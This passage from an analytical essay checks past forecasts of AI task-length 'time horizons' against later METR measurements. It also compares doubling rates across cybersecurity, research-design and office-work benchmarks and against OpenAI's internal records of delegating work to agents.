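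That miss is large for a regression line but ordinary for a random walk. The forecast was about two years old, and in the worked example the typical error at two years was 1.8 doublings if shocks were independent and 2.4 if they persisted. Kwa and colleagues had expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and AI's help with research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. The acceleration that made the forecast wrong began before horizons were that long.

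Some forecasters erred in the other direction. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt revisited arguments he had found reasonably compelling, that a large scale-up of reinforcement learning might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months later. His 135-day doubling time for 2025 covered only part of the year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in 2026, puts the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months and describes Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 as well above its author's expectations.

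*AI 2027* has a mixed record. Its superexponential curve predicted time horizons at 80% success. In a thread on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter read the published chart as showing 4 hours at the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about that date, since Opus 4.6 was still at little more than an hour in February 2026, about two doublings below the curve.

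The *AI 2027* curve was still too high in autumn 2026. Naam calculates a ratio of 111 between the curve and OpenAI's internal figures, and a ratio of 33 between horizons derived from METR's chart and the same figures. Even if one doubts the internal figures, dividing 111 by 33 puts the forecast at 3.4 times the benchmark trend it was meant to predict. The same calculation with Google's figures gives 2.8. However, the result depends on which version of the forecast one scores. The bare formula, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches only about 1 hour 20 minutes by the end of that year.

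AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reached a similar conclusion about the scenario's pace. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put events at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed, so something placed 24 months after publication would take 37. But in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was 5 months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* thus predicted longer horizons than AI systems had, but less help from those systems than METR found. A forecaster could have predicted the horizons correctly and still misjudged their effect on research.

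In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster trend was real.

Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, and had solved four of them reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

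By November, the January forecast looked better than its replacement. A 40-hour horizon is at the 80th percentile of the original range, 0.7 doublings above the median, and at least 1.3 doublings below the revised guess. Another month of growth would bring it to about 50 hours, half of the 100 in the revised guess. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every 3.4 months, which isn't extreme by recent standards. The revision also started from the horizon most likely to be too high, a new record with a very wide interval. Cotra said she didn't take the 12 hours literally, but any overestimate there carries over in full to a forecast built on it.

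The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly in the same period. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier calculations, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They cited TH1.1, the newest systems and a closer look at the existing data.

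| Forecaster | Median date for automated coding, before April 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Another reason for the earlier dates, besides the doubling time, is that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from 3 years to 1. At a constant 4 months per doubling, that change alone would bring the dates forward by about 6 months.

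The earlier table shows that the starting point determines whether the shorter doubling times were an improvement. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 4 months fits November's result well and 5.5 months is too slow, but starting from Opus 4.6, the abandoned 5.5 months fits almost exactly. Seven months of later data isn't enough to choose between the two.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved away from time horizons as the main basis for their dates. Nobody knew what horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend should curve. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but has an even shorter record.

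Sceptics of extrapolation have had to revise their views too. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people who used straight lines on graphs to justify expecting very powerful AI before 2030. In 2026 its author added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!" These forecasts missed by 0.7 to 2.7 doublings over periods of less than two years, some too high and some too low. The sample is small and overlapping, but these errors are about what we would expect from the random walk.

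### When the tasks change before the forecast comes due

All of these scores compare a forecast about one set of tasks with a result from another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1. Projecting the TH1 figure forward to November 2026 at 7 months per doubling gives 10.7 hours, which is 1.9 doublings below the 40-hour result. Starting from the TH1.1 figure gives 16.5 hours, which is 1.3 doublings below. A third of the apparent error would therefore have come from METR's change of tasks rather than from the forecaster's choice of rate.

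The fairest remedy is to re-estimate the starting horizon on the new tasks and score only the growth from that point. The March 2025 forecast passes a rough version of this test in its first year. On TH1 itself, the forecast horizon for November 2025 was 2 hours, while Opus 4.5 was measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. The forecast was 1.3 doublings below the measurement but within its interval.

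The remedy is mostly unavailable for 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), TH1.1 was already nearly saturated, and in June METR couldn't use the tasks it had ready to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The 40-hour figure comes after the move to TH2. If TH2's more open-ended tasks are harder for AI systems than TH1.1 tasks of the same length, TH2 horizons will be shorter, and Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours will look less accurate than it was. Her guess was about the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite at the time, and she doubted that METR could write enough long ones to check it.

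Cotra also questions whether the measure still means the same thing at the lengths that forecasts now reach. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is quite easy to split, and a project of several years nearly always has to be split. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AI systems that reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by handing pieces to one another. A system with the 830-hour horizon would then have much the same ability as one with the 106-hour horizon.

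She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her METR colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A forecast in team time would need a new trend line, because the existing one is based on how long people take working alone.

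## Do other kinds of task show the same rate?

Two kinds of task can have very different doubling times even if AI systems improve equally fast at both. Since the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes, a rise of g in the log-odds α, with no change in the difficulty slope β, lengthens the horizon by

g/β doublings.

A gain of one unit of log-odds is one doubling where β is 1, and four doublings where β is 0.25.

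Suppose that in two fields, AI systems go from 50% to 73% success on one-hour tasks in a year, a gain of one unit in log-odds. If β is 1 in the first field, the horizon there rises from 1 hour to 2, a doubling time of 12 months. If β is 0.25 in the second, the horizon rises from 1 hour to 16, a doubling time of 3 months. Someone who only gives AI systems one-hour tasks would see the same progress in both fields.

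A doubling time therefore depends on both how fast success rates improve and how much task length affects them. The yearly gain in log-odds measures only the improvement. On METR's tasks, β is about 0.6 and horizons have recently doubled about every four months, or three times a year, so the gain is 3 × 0.6, or about 1.8 units a year.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from the published scores of AI systems on nine existing benchmarks. When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, METR fitted both the horizon and β. When only an overall percentage was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. For multiple-choice questions, it allowed for lucky guesses.

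Horizons for competition maths, science questions and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks fell in the middle of this group. On computer use, where an AI system operates websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gap amounts to a lag of about two years. No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential, although the self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

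The human times behind these figures vary a lot in quality.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Competition maths | Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition maths | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | Kwa's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
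| SWE-bench Verified | Changes to existing software | Estimates that OpenAI collected |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Mock AIME shows how much such choices can affect the rate. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then adjusted each question's time for failures by calculating the total time needed if people tried one after another until someone succeeded. The estimated success rate for a strong contestant falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the adjustment widens the range of times from 5-fold to 49-fold, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6.

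That is like a γ of about 2.4, which shortens the doubling time by the same factor. METR's doubling time for Mock AIME is about three months, but it would be roughly seven without the adjustment. METR didn't adjust the times of its own software tasks in this way, because people often failed those for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. The doubling times for Mock AIME and the software tasks therefore use different scales.

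The difficulty slope is unusually steep on LiveCodeBench. METR calculates that it would match the slope for METR's own tasks only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of 5 times. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 5 is 2.3, so the LiveCodeBench slope is about 2.3 times METR's 0.6, or roughly 1.4. When METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench anyway, growth looked faster because the same high scores implied much longer horizons.

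Horizon lengths also differ far more between fields than their growth rates do. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### When longer tasks are hardly harder

METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the AI systems had a β below 0.25, because a time horizon means little when task length hardly affects success. At a β of 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

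Video-MME failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of one minute and 45 minutes gives a β of about 0.14, ignoring lucky guesses. By METR's extrapolation, the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Because the slope is so flat, raising the score on the longer videos from 67.4% to about 70% would double the horizon.

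Long videos may be mostly padding, so METR also used CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI system, on 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with an interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide even to how long a person needs to answer.

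Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what a job paid. METR found this surprising because the work resembles its own tasks, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason.

The slope can also change as AI systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo's success seemed to depend strongly on how long a question takes people, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly did. METR dropped individual results where a system did about equally well on short and long questions, because its horizon could then be almost anything.

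Nguyen and Fithian give a more general test. Suppose one system has a horizon of 10 minutes and a later one has a horizon of 10 hours. If the later system is only slightly more likely to pass tasks of either length, the 60-fold jump in horizon exaggerates the progress.

### Later estimates from other fields

Several later studies apply METR's method to other tasks. For cybersecurity, Peters (2025) combined five benchmarks of hacking tasks in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested AI systems on such tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own set of tasks, which require an AI system to find and exploit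 weaknesses in a target.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* covers the unusual machine learning problems in the WeirdML benchmark. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI systems' performance on tasks to infer how long the tasks take humans. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use units of computing power to measure skill at designing machine learning experiments.

| Study | Level | Doubling time | Range | Source of human times |
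|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 6 minutes, mid-2025 | about 5 months | not given | Experts' times, mostly estimated |
| Lyptus Research | about 3 hours, early 2026 | 5.7 months since 2024 | not given | Security professionals |
| AISI | 16 minutes at 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 4.1 to 5.0, leaving out one system at a time | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |
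| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 38 hours, February 2026 | 4.8 months | 3.8 to 5.8 | Guesses by four AI systems |
| *BRIDGE* | 1 to 2.5 hours, 2025 systems | about 6 months | not given | Inferred from AI systems' results |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 2.3 times an expert's efficiency | 3.0 months since December 2025 | 1.7 to 5.0 | None; the unit is computing power |

The three cybersecurity studies agree much better on how fast horizons double than on how long they are. Projecting the 6-minute horizon in Peters (2025), *extending cyber task horizons*, forward eight months at his own rate gives 18 minutes for February 2026, a tenth of the Lyptus figure. Many of Peters's tasks came from hacking contests, where the recorded time is the fastest team's. He thinks this may be a large part of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software. He also notes that each AI system had only one attempt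 at a task. If these problems shorten every horizon by the same factor, they don't change the doubling time.

It is less clear whether AI capability in cybersecurity doubles as fast as it does on METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. METR's figures for roughly the same periods are 6.4 months and about 3 to 3.6 months, so cybersecurity looks 1.5 to 2 times slower. But when AISI compared horizons at 80% success since late 2024, it found doubling times of 4.7 months for its own tasks and 4.2 months for METR's. Leaving out a single AI system can change AISI's figure by more than that difference.

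AISI's method probably understates growth. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that AI systems read and write), and newer systems benefit most from a higher limit. Without the limit, the systems succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview passed all six tasks that take eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI's cybersecurity tasks have reached the same ceiling as METR's TH1.1 suite.

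WeirdML's human times are the least certain. Nobody timed people on its 17 tasks. Instead, four AI systems guessed how long a typical researcher would need to reach each of five target scores, and their guesses sometimes differed more than tenfold. The benchmark's creator made his own guesses for three tasks, which were a third as long as the AI systems' for the easiest target and an eighth as long for the hardest. The AI systems may therefore overestimate the times, and do so more for harder targets. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.7, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8.

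Without the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on WeirdML is about three times METR's estimate of 12 hours, while GPT-4's is about six times METR's 4 minutes. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons therefore grew by about one doubling less on WeirdML than on METR's tasks. Part of the difference is that WeirdML shows no speed-up in 2024, though it includes few systems from before then.

WeirdML also gives an example of tasks that take people the same time but differ in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon on the high target scores than on the low ones. WeirdML's creator suggests that one task may need a lot of routine code while another needs a short program and one clever idea. Both could take a person a day, but the routine one would be much easier for AI.

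*BRIDGE* doesn't require timing people on new tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI systems' results, then uses a formula to convert difficulty to minutes. The accuracy of its doubling time, about six months, depends on that formula.

### One set of experiments, two doubling times

*TasteVal* shows that the choice of unit can matter more than the choice of field. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or improving an existing system. The AI system under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

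The main measure compares how much computing time an AI system and the expert need to reach a given score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the system needs 20, the system's multiplier is 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among frontier systems, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards.

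Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing time the systems used. Measured that way, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant speed-up.

The two results can both be right because scores rise slowly late in an attempt. Suppose an expert has 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A system that reaches 100 points in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, even if its final score is 110, only 1.1 times the expert's. If each doubling of computing time adds b points, a system that is g points better saves g/b doublings. A small b, like a small β, turns a modest improvement into many doublings.

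The multiplier is the more useful figure for a company short of processors, because it shows how much computing time the company could save. It is a weaker guide to how good the final results are. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI submissions and found no newly invented component in any of them, or in the human experts' submissions. They warn that progress so far has come from tuning and adapting known methods, and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

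AI systems have improved more gradually at a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Since GPT-4 Turbo, the systems have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If that trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

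When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a given gain in general capability improves skill at designing experiments as much in the leading companies' research as it does on *TasteVal*. The companies run many large experiments at once, often without a quick and reliable score, and they have to choose which problems to work on.

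### Workers' ratings of ordinary office tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and used GPT-5 to turn these into specific written assignments. Forty-one AI systems released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, and people judged them.

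The July 2026 version of the study by Mertens and colleagues covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, up from just over 3,000 tasks in the preliminary results. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to an assignment from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. About 60% of the answers were good enough to use unedited.

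Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. In METR's data, they found a drop of 1.08, four times as large. In half of their 22 occupational groups, they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Legal work was one of these, with a success rate of 49.8%, so its 50% horizon has almost no meaning.

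Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months for the horizon across all occupations. They estimated that, for frontier systems, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and fell by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human, or 0.093 per doubling. Dividing 0.41 by 0.093 gives 4.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 months.

This is faster than METR's rate of one doubling every four months, but the yearly gain in log-odds is less than a quarter of METR's 1.8. The table shows the doubling time each gain would produce at different slopes.

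| Difficulty slope β | Gain of 0.41 a year | Gain of 1.8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.093 (workers' ratings) | 2.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 0.25 (METR's cut-off) | 7.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.6 (METR's tasks) | 17.5 months | 4 months |
| 1.4 (LiveCodeBench, roughly) | 41 months | 9.3 months |

If task length mattered as much in office work as it does on METR's tasks, the same improvement in workers' ratings would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half.

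Mertens and colleagues give the same warning about flat slopes and prefer to report success rates. On tasks that take people 1.5 hours, the success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In the same 15 months, the length of task that AI systems could complete with 60% success rose nearly 50-fold, from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours. A worker would notice the higher success rate but would find the 50-fold increase hard to see in practice.

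The doubling time can be shorter even when progress is slower. When Mertens and colleagues counted only the top rating as a success, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the time the failure rate took to halve rose from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years.

The slope may be flat partly because the raters estimated the human times themselves. Random errors in those times flatten the slope without reducing the yearly gain. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. But if smaller errors had halved the slope, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months.

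The assignments were also short. Each had about 150 words of instructions and contained everything needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. They may leave out much of what makes a week-long task hard, such as finding information, keeping track of earlier decisions and revising work after other people comment on it.

Inconsistent ratings would make progress look slower. If 30% of ratings were no better than coin flips, a true rise in success from 50% to 80% would appear as a rise from 50% to 71%, which would cut the gain in log-odds by about a third. An error of that size would explain only a small part of the difference from METR's 1.8 a year.

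### Shared progress or targeted training

We might expect similar rates because the same AI systems take all these tests. A company trains each new large general system with more computing power and better methods, then sells it for every kind of work. If those changes improve the system's general ability, success should rise in many fields at once. Mertens and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Newer systems beat older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks and across most groups of occupations.

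Computer use also kept improving. In 2025 METR didn't know whether a field with such short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Borish (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% in April 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. People had scored 72% on the original. GPT-5.5's score would put the horizon at about 4.5 times the length of a typical benchmark task if the slope were 0.6, or about 20 times if it were 0.3. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and couldn't measure the slope, so the score shows large progress but doesn't give a reliable doubling time.

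Even if general progress lifts every field equally, the doubling times will differ wherever the slopes do.

The argument against the rate carrying over to other tasks is that companies train hardest on tasks that a program can score. Kwa acknowledged this about METR's own suite, and METR says the same of the benchmarks in its comparison, which are nearly always cheap to run and score. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields that are about to progress, which would leave slower fields out of the data.

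Nearly all the short doubling times in this literature come from tasks with a checkable result, such as maths answers, working programs and successful break-ins. The workers' ratings are the main exception, and they show by far the smallest gain in log-odds. That fits the training explanation, but the systems the workers rated also had to answer in a few hundred words without tools, so the gap could come from the kind of test as much as from the kind of training.

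*TasteVal* includes a small experiment that comes closer to separating the two. On four of its tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data for checking progress, so the AI systems had to work out what a good result would be. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The newer system was therefore 8 times as efficient as the older one with the scoring rule and data, and 9.5 times as efficient without them.

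These results show no sign that hiding the score slows the rate of progress, though it does lower the level. But with two AI systems and four tasks, the margins of error are too wide to rule out a large difference in rate. The hidden goal was also a number that a program could compute, so the rate might be different for work in which experts disagree about what counts as good.

A better test would use pairs of tasks from the same field that take people equally long, one that a program can score and one that needs expert judgement. Researchers would give both to the same sequence of AI systems, with the same tools, and compare the gains in log-odds. If general progress is the main cause, the gains should be about equal. If targeted training is the main cause, the gains should be larger on the tasks a program can score, and the gap should widen from late 2024, when companies began releasing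 reasoning systems. Several experts would have to rate each answer, so that inconsistent judgement isn't mistaken for slow progress.

Such a test would need about 75 tasks of each kind to detect, at three standard errors, a gap as large as the one between 1.8 and 0.4 units a year. Detecting a 25% gap, between 1.8 and 1.35, would take about 700 of each. Both estimates assume success rates near 50% and unrelated tasks. Companies still offer some of their older AI systems, so researchers could measure several years of progress at once instead of waiting for new releases.

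## Do benchmark rates hold in real use?

AI companies have large records of the tasks their own staff hand over to AI systems, which nobody designed as tests. OpenAI and Google both published figures from such records in 2026. These figures are the most direct evidence so far on whether benchmark growth rates carry over to real work, but growth rates are harder to estimate from them than from benchmarks.

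### People choose what to delegate

METR gives every AI system the same tasks. At work, people delegate the tasks they think a system can manage, and try harder ones as systems improve. If researchers delegated only tasks they thought a system had a 50% chance of completing, and they judged well, the success rate would stay at 50% for years while the length of the tasks grew from minutes to weeks.

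Comparing only tasks of similar length removes part of this problem, but tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives examples from OpenAI's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished AI systems to users. If a team's delegated work shifted from 10% monitoring and 90% serving code to 40% and 60%, its success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents.

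OpenAI's mix of work shifted in roughly that direction. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post from OpenAI, sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring runs and technical help, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output.

People have also been delegating longer tasks, which would hide progress. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users gave the coding agent a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. Tasks can get longer even within a band such as two to four hours. If the typical task in that band grew from 2.5 to 3.5 hours, about half a doubling, a difficulty slope β of 0.6 per doubling would lower the log-odds of success by 0.29.

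When work is delegated to an agent, nobody times a person doing the same work, so the human times are guesses. Success is also harder to define than on METR's tasks, where the system works alone, because a researcher can correct the agent halfway through, supply a fact that the instructions left out, or change their mind about what they wanted.

### How OpenAI classified its tasks

For the September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks in several ranges of estimated human time.

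Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 40 tasks in 100 have an unclear outcome and 46% of the other 60 succeed. That makes about 28 known successes, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. The growth rate is reliable only if unclear tasks stay about as common, and succeed about as often, from one month to the next.

Random mistakes by the classifier would make progress look slower. If it misjudged one success in ten and one failure in ten, a measured rise from 23% to 46% would mean a true rise from 16% to 45%, a gain of 1.44 in log-odds instead of the measured 1.05. Mistakes that depend on the agent are more worrying, because the measured gain will be too large if newer agents write more convincing accounts of work they haven't finished.

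On November 18 OpenAI published a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), with newer figures and an updated method. EconoTimes reports success rates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

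OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Stronger systems and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

These rates would be much higher if they included successes with human help. In the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that still held in October, an unassisted rate of 35% would mean an overall rate above 70%. At a β of 0.6, the difference between 35% and 70% corresponds to 2.4 doublings of task length, a factor of more than 5.

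That helps to reconcile the table with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as AI that can do clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. But OpenAI's agents were still failing, or needing help, on most half-day tasks.

### What doubling time the figures imply

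If g is the gain in log-odds over a period of m months, the horizon grows by g/β doublings, so the doubling time is

T = m × β / g.

The gain on two-to-four-hour tasks was 1.05 over the seven months from March to October, so the doubling time T is 6.7 months if β is 1 and 4.0 months if β is 0.6. A β of 0.6 is the average on METR's tasks, and a β of 1 is roughly what we would expect if every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure. Neither value comes from OpenAI.

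The dates add a smaller uncertainty. The Rundown AI and EconoTimes both give March and October without exact days, so the gap could be between six and eight months. With a β of 0.6, T is then between 3.4 and 4.6 months.

The two bands also give a rough estimate of β. The middle of the longer band is twice the middle of the shorter one, so β is the drop in log-odds between them, which was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The average, 0.58, is close to METR's figure. Using that average for both months, the gains in both bands give a doubling time of 3.5 months. Using a separate β for each month gives 5.0 months for the 50% horizon.

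On these figures, success at delegated research improved about as fast as METR's benchmark trend, or somewhat more slowly. But if a third of the gain in the shorter band came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, the agents' own gain would be 0.70, and T would be 6.0 months instead of 4.0.

How much people use agents is a much worse guide to capability, partly because it doesn't show whether the agents' work is any good. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI computation a day at public prices. By October the figure was $2,400, which would be a doubling about every month. OpenAI said such increases can come from a switch to more expensive systems or changes in how the agents behave, as well as from more activity. The agents' total working time rose more slowly, from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 in October, if the two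 posts counted it the same way.

### Naam's comparison

Two companies' records suggest that AI does far worse at real work than METR's chart implies. Naam compared 80% horizons from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (the document describing that system) with 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks. The benchmark horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR.

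| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Benchmark horizon of the matching AI systems | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Benchmark horizon of the best system, September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |

The times in minutes are 26.7 hours divided by Naam's ratios. If the comparison of matching systems uses the same internal figures, its benchmark horizon is about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

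Those matched figures are plausible. The best systems had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours in November, and METR's 80% horizons are usually a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% horizons, which suggests 7 to 10 hours. The 26.7-hour figure is therefore roughly three to four times too long, so the ratios of 33 and 41 describe the gap more fairly than 133 and 177.

Even a 33-fold gap may come largely from a difference in whose time is counted. METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers when Kwa and colleagues compared them. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of OpenAI's researchers would take, a job that counts as half an hour on OpenAI's scale would count as several hours on METR's. Correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. It would not change the doubling time, because the correction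 is a constant factor.

Naam's stronger claim is that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than the METR trend would predict. OpenAI's March and October percentages allow a rough check over a slightly longer period.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two bands | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slope for each month | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
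| 80%, separate slope for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, same slope for both months | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80%, same slope for both months | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the table reproduces Naam's finding. The 80% horizon barely grows, because the success curve is flatter in October than in March. But the 50% horizon more than doubles in the same seven months, and 50% is much closer to the measured success rates.

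No success rate in the two bands is above 46%, so any 80% horizon calculated from them is a long extrapolation. The percentages are also rounded to whole numbers. Depending on the unrounded values, the 80% horizon with separate slopes could have doubled in six months or shrunk by a quarter, while the 50% doubling time would stay between 4.1 and 6.3 months. Barry's finding that a shared slope predicts best on METR's data is some reason to prefer the last two rows, where the rate at 80% matches the benchmark trend.

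OpenAI's figures therefore support a large difference in level but only weakly support a difference in rate. Google's figures provide no evidence about the rate, because they include only one horizon and estimating a rate requires horizons from at least two dates.

### Impossible tasks, the index and Anthropic's lead

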